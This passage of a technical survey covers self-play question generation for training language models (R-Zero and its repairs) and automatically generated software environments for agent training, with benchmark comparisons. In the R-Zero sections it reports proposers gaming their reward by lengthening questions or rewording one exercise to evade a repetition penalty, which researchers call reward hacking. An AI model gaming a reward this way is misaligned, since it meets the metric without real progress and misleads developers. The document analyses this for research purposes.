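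The researchers tested whether these questions cause the decline by training the same base model on two versions of a dataset with 1,273 questions. Both versions shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second while trying to keep their subject and difficulty. The model trained on the repaired version finished at 49.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the original version and 46.2 before any training. The invalid questions had thus cancelled almost the entire gain, although repairs by a strong model may improve questions in other ways too.

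The share of questions counted as invalid depends heavily on the judge. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a variant of R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and weaker judge, rated 90 per cent of the filtered questions as well posed. Li, Huang and colleagues used a stricter definition, which also counted a question as invalid if the judge couldn't assess it. The systems also differed, because the solver in Dineen and colleagues' variant trains on the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority answer. But that answer was correct for only 29 per cent of the filtered questions, so most of the training data was faulty by either count.

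### The same exercise in new words

Once a proposer finds a type of question that reliably splits the vote, it can earn the same reward again by making small changes to the question. R-Zero's penalty is meant to prevent this, but it compares wording. For example, one puzzle gives 20 heads and 56 legs and asks how many of the animals are rabbits rather than chickens, while another gives 20 vehicles and 56 wheels and asks how many are cars rather than motorcycles. The puzzles share few words, but both reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56.

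Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, use a similar pair of puzzles to explain what they call "diversity illusion". During an R-Zero run, the repetition penalty went down, which would normally mean that the questions were becoming more varied. But repetition of the underlying solution methods went up, both within a round and between rounds. The penalty can't detect repetition between rounds because it compares questions only with others in the current batch, so a proposer can reuse a puzzle from an earlier round without being penalized.

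The penalty makes the problem worse because it grows with the size of a question's group. If one type of question fills 33 per cent of a batch and BLEU puts them all in one group, each question loses 0.33 of its reward. If BLEU spreads them evenly over 22 groups, each loses 0.015. In round five, Li, Huang and colleagues found that the most common type in a sample of 200 questions was split across 22 BLEU groups. The three most common types made up 59.5 per cent of the sample.

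Other measurements based on wording are just as hard to interpret. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered. But the questions became much longer during the recovery, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs even when their content is no more varied. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to length rather than deeper reasoning, and call it reward hacking. This is plausible, because longer questions give a model more chances to make mistakes that split the vote, but they didn't compare questions of equal length.

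Dineen and colleagues examined the questions round by round and found that most of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds. It was visible in measures including the Vendi score, which uses numerical representations of the questions' meaning to estimate how many distinct kinds a set contains, and an estimate of how much a model can learn from the set. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, stayed flat throughout, so a developer tracking only that score would have missed the collapse.

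### Repairs aimed at variety

Vocabulary dropout, the method of Dineen and colleagues, blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, but never the symbols needed for formatting. The proposer can't settle on one fixed template because some of the tokens it needs will be missing from the next batch. Raising the randomness of the proposer's choices would be simpler, but at high settings it produced too few usable questions to fill a batch.

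With 25 per cent of tokens blocked, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8 across six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, compared with 39.4 without blocking. The smaller model gained one point with 15 per cent of tokens blocked, but fell below the baseline with 25 per cent blocked. Its questions were longer than the baseline's, so length alone is not a sign of decline.

Dineen and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from the questions themselves. They had GPT-5-mini verify the final questions from both 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those with correct answers, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on questions written with blocked tokens scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary questions.

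The method does not improve correctness. In every version of the experiment, the share of correct answers fell from 56–81 per cent in the first round to 32–39 per cent in the last, and blocking tokens while the proposer wrote the training questions lowered the share slightly further. Dineen and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the solver's answers cannot distinguish hard questions from badly posed ones.

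R-Diverse instead changes how the system recognises repetition. A separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python program that solves it, with generic variables replacing specific objects such as chickens or cars. Another model turns the program into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists. It also stores the lists from earlier rounds, so the proposer loses reward for repeating earlier material. Old questions are mixed into the solver's training data so that the solver doesn't forget them.

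Li, He and colleagues report that R-Diverse scored 52.6 with the 4-billion-parameter model after five rounds, 3.5 points above R-Zero's score after three. Li, Huang and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they rebuilt R-Diverse from its description. Taking the best of five rounds for each system, they measured 49.8 for R-Diverse and 49.1 for R-Zero.

### Repairs that bring in judgment

R-Few, by Yu and colleagues, adds questions and answers from a collection that other researchers gathered from the web. The proposer receives up to five of these as examples before it writes a question. The solver also trains on the collected questions, and their answers count extra in its reward. As a result, question length and variety stayed stable.

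R-Few uses more data than its name suggests. The collection has 232,000 entries, so the 1 per cent version uses about 2,300 and the 5 per cent version about 11,600. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the 5 per cent version averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full collection. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 50.7, well below the 54.3 from the full collection. The choice of examples also affects what the model learns. For instance, physics examples helped most with physics questions.

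R-Quest, from Li, Huang and colleagues, trains the solver before self-play begins so that it learns to reject invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled 2,240 questions from earlier R-Zero runs as valid or invalid and supplied answers to the valid ones. The base model then trained on most of this set. It received a reward of 1 for answering correctly or correctly rejecting a question, and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question.

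During self-play, each new question passes through these steps:

1. The solver responds nine times, with the option of calling the question invalid. If u, the share of responses that do so, is more than half, the proposer gets a negative reward of 1/2 − u.
2. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the batch. If any of them is the same exercise in different words, the reward is 0.
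3. Otherwise the solver answers ten more times, and the proposer gets half of R-Zero's uncertainty reward.

If one exercise makes up a share p of the batch, a question of that type passes the second step with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43 per cent when p is 0.1 and 6 per cent when p is 0.3. A stricter check, against 16 questions instead of 8, produced more variety but lower scores, possibly because it also blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

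| Qwen3-4B-Base, average of seven mathematics benchmarks | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play (untrained base model) | 46.17 | 46.17 |
| Best round | 49.10 (third) | 51.92 (tenth) |
| Tenth round | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Change from base model after ten rounds | −11.57 | +5.75 |

R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check. Removing the repetition check led to a milder decline, and performance stayed above the base model's. This suggests that invalid questions do more damage over a long run than repetitive ones.

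The solver still often misjudges whether a question is valid. After ten rounds, it rejected 86 per cent of the invalid held-out questions, but its published balanced accuracy of 72.9 per cent implies that it also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. This wastes usable questions, but a proposer can easily write replacements.

GPT-5.6-Sol also judged R-Quest's questions and rated at least 94.5 per cent of them valid from round four on. This figure may be unreliable, since the solver had learned to judge validity from the same model. The benchmark scores are more convincing because the benchmarks use other people's questions and answers. However, a tenth of the solver's training data in each round came from the labelled set, which included correct answers, and these may account for some of R-Quest's stability.

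### More solvers and a trained judge

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for questions on which several solvers disagree, rather than questions on which one solver gives inconsistent answers. This could expose an error like the cancelled percentages if one solver makes it and another doesn't. However, copies of the same base model are likely to share such errors, and an ambiguous question can cause disagreement among any number of solvers.

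*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects to uncertainty rewards for another reason. It trains a model to use tools on questions about images, and the model's uncertainty doesn't show whether a tool would help. The solver may be just as uncertain about a blurry photograph as about a small label that it could read by zooming in.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that is trained alongside the proposer and the solver. The judge can assess a whole response instead of only counting votes on the final answer. But if it starts from the same model as the solver and learns only from data generated in the loop, it can approve the solver's mistakes. R-Quest's judge avoided some of this problem because its initial training came from a stronger model.

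Voting does not work for open-ended writing. Six of ten solutions to an equation may give the same number, but ten letters of condolence will all be different, and the most typical one need not be the best. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to this kind of writing. No reference answer exists for it even in principle, so it is harder to notice if the model's standards drift.

### Whether the repaired systems still run on zero data

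The "zero" in R-Zero, like that in *Absolute Zero*, refers only to training tasks. People wrote the instruction to the proposer, which asks for competition problems that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. People also supply the benchmark answers that help a developer decide when to stop. R-Zero scores best when the process ends after a few rounds, and the votes alone would not show that accuracy had begun to fall.

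Some repairs add more to this than others. The scores below are comparable only within a row, because the researchers used different benchmarks and settings.

| System | Outside information added | Model size | Score | R-Zero's score in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout | none | 8 billion | 43.8 | 39.4 |
| R-Diverse | a coding model and a model that compares programs | 8 billion | 56.5 | 54.7 |
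| R-Few (5 per cent) | about 11,600 questions with answers from the web | 8 billion | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| R-Quest | 2,240 questions labelled by a stronger model | 4 billion | 51.9 | 49.1 at its best, 34.6 after ten rounds |

Only vocabulary dropout adds nothing from outside, but it does not reduce the decline in correct answers. R-Diverse needs no extra answers, but it depends on two models that other developers trained on large amounts of code. R-Few is openly a compromise. R-Quest makes no calls to a stronger model once self-play has begun, as Li, Huang and colleagues stress, but its solver keeps training on that model's labels in every round.

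The amounts are small compared with an ordinary training set, and for small models they are easy to obtain. But a company that trains the strongest model available has no stronger one to check which questions are valid. It would need people to label the questions, or a judge that improves without outside help, and R-Quest's results do not show that such a judge is possible.

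## Writing whole software environments from scratch

Self-play tasks either run in existing software, such as Python, or need no software. They don't give a model practice in buying a mug or rebooking a flight, which requires an app with data in it. A language model can write that app as well as the tasks. The app's database records the outcome of every attempt, so a verifier can check the database instead of relying on a vote.

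### Building a shop

SynthAPI, the Apple system behind the red-mug example, starts with a category such as "shopping". Szot and colleagues have Gemini 3.1 Pro invent an app in that category and list everything a person can do in it, such as starting a return or applying a promo code. The prompt excludes account management, such as changing a password, and anything that involves a second app. The finished lists have 31 to 143 entries.

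Gemini then works out what kinds of records these actions need, such as products, addresses, carts and reviews. It writes a Python class for each kind, which names the fields of a record but contains no records. The median app has 55 classes.

Next, Gemini writes the tools. They can use four database operations (create, read, update and delete), each of which is logged, so a verifier can check what happened during an attempt as well as how it ended. The median app has 144 tools. Across all apps, about 60 per cent of the tools change data and the rest only read it.

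### Adding a task

To create a task, a program draws a few actions, usually two, from the app's list, and Gemini writes instructions that use them. The prompt includes earlier instructions so that Gemini doesn't repeat them. Each instruction must be short and unambiguous, and must require an action rather than a factual answer. "Buy a red mug" would qualify, unlike "How much is the red mug?"

Gemini writes the verifier before the shop's database contains any products. The verifier therefore has to check for an order that contains a red mug, rather than for a product number such as 318, which doesn't exist yet. This lets SynthAPI reuse one instruction and one verifier with up to four different databases.

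The first batch of data contains what the task requires and has a median of 59 records. Up to three further batches add distractors, such as a red bowl or last year's orders. For each new batch, the prompt contains the earlier batches and an instruction to generate different kinds of records. The new records must not complete the task in advance or make it impossible.

Finally, Gemini writes the oracle solution, which may call only the tools available to the solver. A program then filters the task by running the verifier before and after the solution.

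The solver gets the instruction and a few functions for looking up apps, tools and their documentation. It then has 32 turns to write and run Python code. The verifier runs only when the solver declares the task finished, so a solver that buys the mug but never declares that it has finished gets no reward.

The 458,752 tasks average 7,168 per app, but they still leave much of the software unused. With 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks used a median of 51 per cent of an app's tools. An oracle solution tests only the tools it calls, so a faulty tool that no task needs can remain in the app, where a solver may still come across it.

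### Other orders of work

Other generators produce the same parts in a different order. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 write the tasks before the software. GPT-5 expanded 100 names of popular websites into 1,000 app descriptions and wrote ten tasks for each. It then designed and filled a database with only the tables these tasks need, and wrote only the tools they need. A task is therefore less likely to require something the app can't do. But *Agent World Model* has no oracle solution, so nothing proves that a particular task is possible.

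*ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao et al., 2026) starts with the tools and derives the database from them. A tool that submits a job application, for example, implies a table of jobs and a table of applications. To create a task, a model first writes the solution as a program that chains tool calls, and creates data on which the program runs. It then writes the request that the program fulfils. Each task therefore has a solution, but the request can be incomplete. If the program orders a mug with gift wrapping and the request doesn't mention the wrapping, the solver lacks the information it needs to complete the task.

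Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnvScaler* that tasks derived from chains of tool calls are often poor. They generate the starting data first, then ask a model for a challenging task that fits it. They also derive their 191 apps differently, by having a model read two existing collections of tool-use tasks and infer what kind of software each task would need.

*CodeGym* turns existing programming problems into environments, so it doesn't start from scratch (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*). In one example, the problem is to find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. Instead of writing a program, the solver uses three tools. The first reveals the target and the length of the list, the second reveals the number at a chosen position, and the third submits an answer. If the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14,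 20 and the target is 8, the solver can look at three positions and then submit 9.

The correct answers come from the solution that accompanied the programming problem, so an error in the new tools can make a task impossible without changing the answer the verifier accepts. To find impossible tasks, a model writes ten programs that use the tools, and an environment stays in the collection only if at least one passes every test. Further filters remove tasks that need fewer than ten tool calls or that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves more than once in four attempts. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the remaining tasks raised its average score on six benchmarks from 42.3 to 49.6, compared with 46.2 without the filters.

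*AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2025) generates small game worlds, mainly to measure how well agents learn. A model turns a theme into a structured description and then into code with separate layers for the rules, what the player can observe, and how the game presents it. The same rules can produce a game with a full map and one in which the player sees only nearby squares. Some games reverse the usual meaning of words, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Of 100 themes, 65 led to games that passed all checks, and the researchers selected 36 of these.

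Some generators write websites, where a solver clicks and types instead of calling functions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes *AutoWebWorld*, which models a site as a finite state machine, that is, a list of possible states and the moves between them. A program can then list routes through the site and check whether a solver reached the right state.

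| Generator | Starting material | Environments | Tools per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAPI | eight categories | 64 | 144 (median) |
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 | 35 |
| EnvScaler | two collections of tasks | 191 | 19 |
| ScaleEnv | short domain names | 16 | about 50 |
| AutoEnv | 100 themes | 36 | 6 |
| CodeGym | programming problems with solutions | 13,000 | 6.5 |

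The number of environments is not very informative without the number of tools. CodeGym has about 200 times as many environments as SynthAPI, but each CodeGym environment is a single puzzle, while a SynthAPI shop supports thousands of tasks.

Generation is cheap compared with the $200 to $2,000 that companies typically pay suppliers for one task. AutoEnv's games cost $4.12 each on average. Wang and colleagues paid $57.09 in model fees per 100 samples, or about 57 cents for an app with ten tasks. These figures leave out the researchers' time.

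### Testing the software

Agent World Model runs each piece of generated code and returns any error message to GPT-5, which has up to five attempts to fix the code. This finds crashes, but it does not detect code that runs without errors and still does the wrong thing, such as a checkout that charges the wrong amount.

Wang and colleagues later had two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for bugs in 100 of their apps. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 per cent of the apps and Claude in 83 per cent. Many affected only unusual inputs, such as an empty field. In GPT-5.1's review, bugs blocked 14.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 57.1 per cent in EnvScaler. In Claude's review, the figures were 11.5 and 46.8 per cent. The models may have missed some bugs and reported some that don't exist, and the comparison comes from the team that built Agent World Model.

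Between 24 and 28 per cent of the training tasks, depending on the model, remained unsolved throughout training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard, but if bugs block more than a tenth of tasks, some of the unsolved ones were probably impossible.

EnvScaler tests each app's tools by having one model send 100 requests without seeing the code. Some requests are deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the code and the change in the data, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. EnvScaler keeps an app if at least 85 per cent of the responses pass, so an app can enter training with known faults.

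In ScaleEnv, one model writes a tool while another writes tests for it, including the expected final state of the database. If a test fails, a third model revises the tool or the test data. While building a task, the system also executes the tools with real arguments and corrects the data when a call fails. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without this execution step. On the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the model scored 38.4 before training, 42.3 after training without the step, and 50.9 after training with it. On the airline part, the model trained without the step did slightly worse than the original Qwen3-8B.

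### Scoring an attempt

SynthAPI's verifier returns only true or false. EnvScaler splits a task into conditions, writes a test for each, and uses the share of passed tests as the reward. If the conditions for the mug task are that a new order exists, that it contains a mug and that the mug is red, a solver that buys a blue mug gets two thirds of the reward. This gives the training algorithm more information about a partly successful attempt. But if one condition is that the solver orders nothing else, a solver that does nothing still gets part of the reward.

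ScaleEnv compares the solver's final database with the one its reference chain produced. Prices and quantities have to match exactly, while free text only has to mean the same thing. The solver can use different steps from the reference chain. But if the user asks for a red mug, the shop sells two, and the chain bought the first, a solver that buys the second may fail even though it did what the user asked.

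In Agent World Model, a program compares the database before and after the attempt. GPT-5 then uses this comparison and a transcript to judge whether the attempt succeeded, and it can attribute a failure to the environment. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.5 on τ²-bench when trained with this combination, compared with 29.6 with the program alone and 26.4 with GPT-5 judging from only the transcript. Tu and colleagues also found that a model judge was worse than a database check, but by only two points. The program alone may have done poorly in Agent World Model because impossible tasks and faulty tests had not been removed beforehand.

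### Replacing the code with a language model

A generator can also leave out the code, in which case a second language model simulates the software by reading each tool call and writing a response. In *SynthTools* (2025), this model first checks whether the arguments fit the tool's description. If they do, it writes the response, using a description of the current data when the call depends on that data. Another model judges the simulations and filters out tools whose simulation is prone to errors.

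*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) presents SimSAT, which simulates an app from only a description of its functions and so saves a great deal of programming. A stronger model solves tasks in the simulated app, and a smaller model can learn from its attempts. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses simulated responses for reinforcement learning as well as for imitation.

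The drawback is that the simulator has to keep track of the data itself. Suppose a shop has one red mug left, and a solver buys it, then searches for red mugs again. In a programmed shop, the purchase reduces the stock to zero, so a correctly written search finds nothing. A simulator has to infer from the earlier conversation that the mug is gone. This becomes harder as an attempt gets longer and involves more records.

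Inconsistency also interferes with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If the user wants a mug for under $10, and the simulator generates a price of $8 in one attempt and $80 in another, the two attempts no longer face the same task, and the difference in reward partly reflects the simulated prices. In executable environments, every attempt can start from an exact copy of the same database.

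Simulation also takes a lot of compute during training. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 attempts per training step with up to 20 turns each, so a simulator would have to produce as many as 20,480 responses per step. Ordinary code can answer each call with almost no compute.

Software can be consistent and still be wrong. A faulty checkout makes the same mistake every time, and generated code often fails on unexpected requests. Unhandled inputs accounted for 44 per cent of the bugs that Wang and colleagues found by hand in their apps. A simulator might handle such inputs, for example by treating a customer's "two" as 2. Song and colleagues compare real, simulated and programmed environments on five properties, including consistency and stability, and give programmed environments full marks on all five. The bugs in their own apps suggest that these marks are too high.

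Wang and colleagues compared both approaches with the same tasks and tools. One version ran the generated code, and in the other, GPT-5 simulated it.

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (function calls) | 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| | 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| | 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
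| | 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

Executable environments did better in all six cases, and simulation left the model worse than before training in three. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to more consistent responses, but another of their experiments suggests a second cause. When they kept the executable apps but had GPT-5 judge attempts from the transcript alone, the three models averaged 57.6 on BFCLv3 and 24.4 on τ²-bench, slightly below the simulation averages of 58.6 and 25.5. Much of the advantage of executable software may therefore come from the database it provides to the verifier, and less from the responses it gives the solver.

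### The comparison on AppWorld

Szot and colleagues compare SynthAPI with several simulated datasets on the 417 tasks in the harder part of AppWorld, whose apps run as code.

| Training data | Tool responses | 4-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.7 | 26.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | simulated | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| ToolACE | simulated | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Nemotron-Agentic | simulated | 17.5 | 20.8 |
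| SimSAT | simulated | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| SynthAPI, 32,768 tasks | executed | 45.0 | 56.2 |
| SynthAPI, all tasks | executed | 66.4 | 77.0 |

The first three datasets made the 9-billion-parameter model worse. Szot and colleagues conclude that the skills learned from ToolAlpaca (2023) and ToolACE (2024) hardly transfer to long tasks in which the data change. They describe the 335,000 simulated interactions in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic as relatively simple and short.

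SimSAT also simulates its tool responses, yet it raised the same model from 26.4 to 65.4, so simulation alone can't explain these results. SimSAT's tasks are longer, and its simulator keeps track of changes to the data. These differences seem to matter more than whether code produces the responses.

SynthAPI's 11.6-point lead over SimSAT with the larger model isn't clear evidence for executable environments either. With 32,768 tasks, in the mix that Szot and colleagues' scaling law recommends, SynthAPI scored below SimSAT at both model sizes. It scored higher only with four passes through the full dataset. Szot and colleagues also took the scores for SimSAT, ToolACE and ToolAlpaca from the SimSAT paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. SynthAPI also led on BFCL, but the training methods differed even more there.

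Both SynthAPI and SimSAT trained their models to imitate a stronger one, which puts simulation at less of a disadvantage than reinforcement learning would. A researcher can discard an inconsistent simulated attempt before training on it, whereas reinforcement learning needs new responses throughout training. The results on AppWorld are therefore compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because simulation can produce good examples to imitate and still be a poor setting for trial and error.

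### Generated environments in released models

Several developers of large models also use automated environment construction. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports more than 10,000 verifiable environments in nine programming languages. People wrote most of the software in them, because the pipeline takes real issues from thousands of code repositories and automates getting each repository to run. There are several environments per repository, so an "environment" in this count is closer to a single task than to a SynthAPI shop. Z.ai also generated environments for command-line work and built one for making slides, in which a program renders the slides and checks their layout.

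According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's pipeline for DeepSeek-V3.2 created thousands of executable environments for general agents, but DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments. They also say that Alibaba's Tongyi team, which develops the Qwen models, generates environments for imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the systems that use simulated tool responses. Developers have thus used both executable environments and simulated tool responses, but the number of environments doesn't show how much they contributed to a finished model.

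*Agent-World* (2026) describes in more detail how existing models produce training data for a new one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B finds material for environments and writes the tasks, the code and the scoring criteria. An internal version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 then produces 40,000 example attempts, which the new model imitates before reinforcement learning begins.

### What people still supply

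People set the boundaries in all these systems. They chose SynthAPI's categories, database operations and filter rule, and wrote the prompts that define what counts as a good task. Wang and colleagues had their generator skip login screens and websites that people only read, and limited how many apps could come from one category. People also chose thresholds such as EnvScaler's 85 per cent.

The starting material can also affect the results. Models trained with EnvScaler scored higher on τ²-bench than those trained with Agent World Model, but lower on BFCLv3, where the 8-billion-parameter model fell well below its untrained score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the existing tasks EnvScaler starts from overlap with those in τ²-bench. A simpler possible explanation is that EnvScaler trains models on conversations with a simulated user, which τ²-bench requires and Agent World Model doesn't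 include.

Conversations are hard to program, so even executable environments use a language model for them. In ScaleEnv, the database is code, but Qwen2.5-72B plays the customer. If the model changes the customer's request halfway through, it can introduce the same kind of inconsistency as a shop simulated by a language model.

People also supply the evaluation benchmarks. AppWorld, BFCLv3 and τ²-bench come from other research groups, and without them a developer could measure only how well a model does in generated apps, which can be misleading. In CodeGym, after Qwen2.5-32B learned to imitate solutions made from the oracle programs, its accuracy on new CodeGym environments rose from 30.1 to 65.6 per cent, but its average on outside benchmarks fell from 42.3 to 41.3.

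The variety of the apps may depend more on the parts of the pipeline that people designed than on the choice of model. Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B. Between 77 and 99 per cent of the app code ran successfully, depending on the model, but the apps were about equally varied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the variety comes from the pipeline. It's also possible that the three models tend to put similar things in an app because they were trained on much of the same text and code.

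## Deriving tasks from documentation, code repositories and existing software

A language model that generates a simulated shop from scratch has to specify what the shop sells, how returns work and when an order can no longer be cancelled, and it will tend to choose the most common options. Starting from material that people made for other purposes removes some of this guesswork. A web article supplies facts, the documentation of an online service supplies tools, and a working program supplies constraints, because it rejects requests that its programmers didn't allow.

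Existing material can also supply part of the standard for success, though how much depends on the material.

| Starting material | What already exists | What the model writes | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool documentation | names, inputs and outputs of the tools | code, data and requests | the database after a reference solution |
| Text | facts and explanations | a question and its answer | the answer the model took from the text |
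| Code repository | a program and its tests | a bug and a report about it | the repository's own tests |
| Running software | tools, data and rules | a request, sometimes a verifier | a state the software reached, or a written test |

Code repositories provide the most independent standard for checking solutions, since programmers wrote the tests for their own use. When tasks come from documentation or existing software, a model still determines the correct result, but it can use the source material as well as its own memory.

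### From tool descriptions to tasks

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) starts from written descriptions of tools. A large model, Qwen3-Thinking-235B, uses the descriptions to determine which fields the database needs and to write Python code for each tool. It then maps the tools, drawing an arrow from one to another if the output of the first is likely to be a valid input for the second. In a shop, an arrow would lead from the search tool, which returns a product number, to the tool that puts a product in the cart.

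Random walks along these arrows produce thousands of tool sequences. AutoForge merges some of them to create tasks with several goals, and adds steps that require reasoning instead of a tool, such as adding up prices. The model then fills the database and writes a request that fits the sequence. AutoForge runs the sequence, stores the resulting database and trims the request to the information a solver needs. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final database exactly matches the stored one, and 0 otherwise.

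As in ScaleEnv, a solver can take a different route to the same result, but a mistake in the reference solution makes the stored database wrong. If the request is for two mugs and the model enters a quantity of 1 when it runs the reference solution, a solver that orders two mugs fails.

The researchers generated only 10 environments with 1,078 tasks. They first trained Qwen3-Thinking-30B to imitate successful attempts and then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model's score rose from 58.8 to 74.8 in retail, from 58.0 to 62.0 in airline and from 26.3 to 76.3 in telecom. On VitaBench tasks that span several services, its score rose only from 16.0 to 17.5.

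The simulated customer had a large effect on these scores. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer, the same trained model's telecom score rose from 76.3 to 90.4. Telecom customers have to use tools themselves, so a weak model in that role can make a task impossible. During training, AutoForge uses another model to look for mistakes by the simulated customer and excludes the affected attempts. Without this step, rewards began to fall late in training.

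AutoForge needs someone to supply the documentation, whereas *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search agent to find it online. The agent looks for gaps in the existing collection of environments, then reads API documentation (instructions for writing programs that use a service), technical reports and usage examples. A second agent writes the database and tools, and a third tests them and returns error reports. The agents produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in fields such as travel, finance and office work.

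EnvFactory also chooses its tool sequences differently. A customer can name a city but won't know a hotel's internal number. If a booking tool requires that number, EnvFactory goes back and adds a tool that lists hotels, so the solver can find everything the customer can't provide. A model then rewrites the requests to sound less like instruction lists, for example by leaving out details that the solver can infer. With 250 training examples of each kind, the rewriting raised scores on the function-calling benchmark BFCLv3 by only 0.4 to 1.0 points.

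EnvFactory's reward compares both the final database and the tool calls with those from a reference attempt, because looking something up doesn't change the database. Giving the two comparisons equal weight worked better than using either alone.

The most relevant results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real servers. Training with EnvFactory raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 5.2 to 13.8 per cent, while EnvScaler reached 9.6 per cent with more than four times as many tasks. This fits the idea that real documentation prepares a model for real tools, but the two systems also differ in their training methods and in the models that produced their examples. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, training with EnvFactory lowered the same model's score from 21.9 to 13.2. A version trained only to imitate examples scored 12.3, so the drop occurred even without reinforcement learning.

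Documentation can be incomplete or out of date. The description of a cancellation tool may list its input and output but leave out that a customer can't cancel an order after it ships. The model building the environment then has to invent a rule or allow every cancellation. If a company has since renamed an input, a solver trained on the old description will learn to make calls that the real service rejects. EnvFactory's tests check whether the tools run, match the design and change the database as expected, but they don't call the real service, so an environment based on outdated documentation can pass them all. Neither AutoForge nor EnvFactory compares its tools with the services they imitate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

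### Questions from a text that the solver can't see

Unlike R-Zero, *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. The proposer receives a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question, along with an answer taken from the passage. The solver, which is the same model in another role, receives only the question and is rewarded if its answer matches the proposer's.

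One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien planet. The planet's moon is as large as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as large as the Sun. The solver has to find the distance to the star. Two objects look equally large if their diameters are in the same proportion to their distances, so the answer is

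1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km.

The closest of the four options is 149.6 million km, the Earth's distance from the Sun in the passage. The solver needs to know the Sun's diameter, but it can work out the rest without the passage.

The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's pass rate over eight attempts:

reward = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The reward is 1 if half the attempts succeed, 0.82 if two out of eight do, and 0.04 if all or none do. This favours questions of medium difficulty but, like Absolute Zero's reward, can favour questions on which the solver is only guessing. If the solver picks at random among four options, the proposer's average reward is about 0.68.

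Liu and colleagues ran SPICE and its competitors with the same infrastructure and averaged the scores over 11 mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

The documents explain only part of SPICE's lead. In a separate comparison using the 4-billion-parameter model, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. It also scored 40.7 with documents but Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer. Choosing questions of the right difficulty therefore seems to matter at least as much as having a text to read.

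The subject of the documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents. So a developer who wants to improve a model in some field has to find documents about that field.

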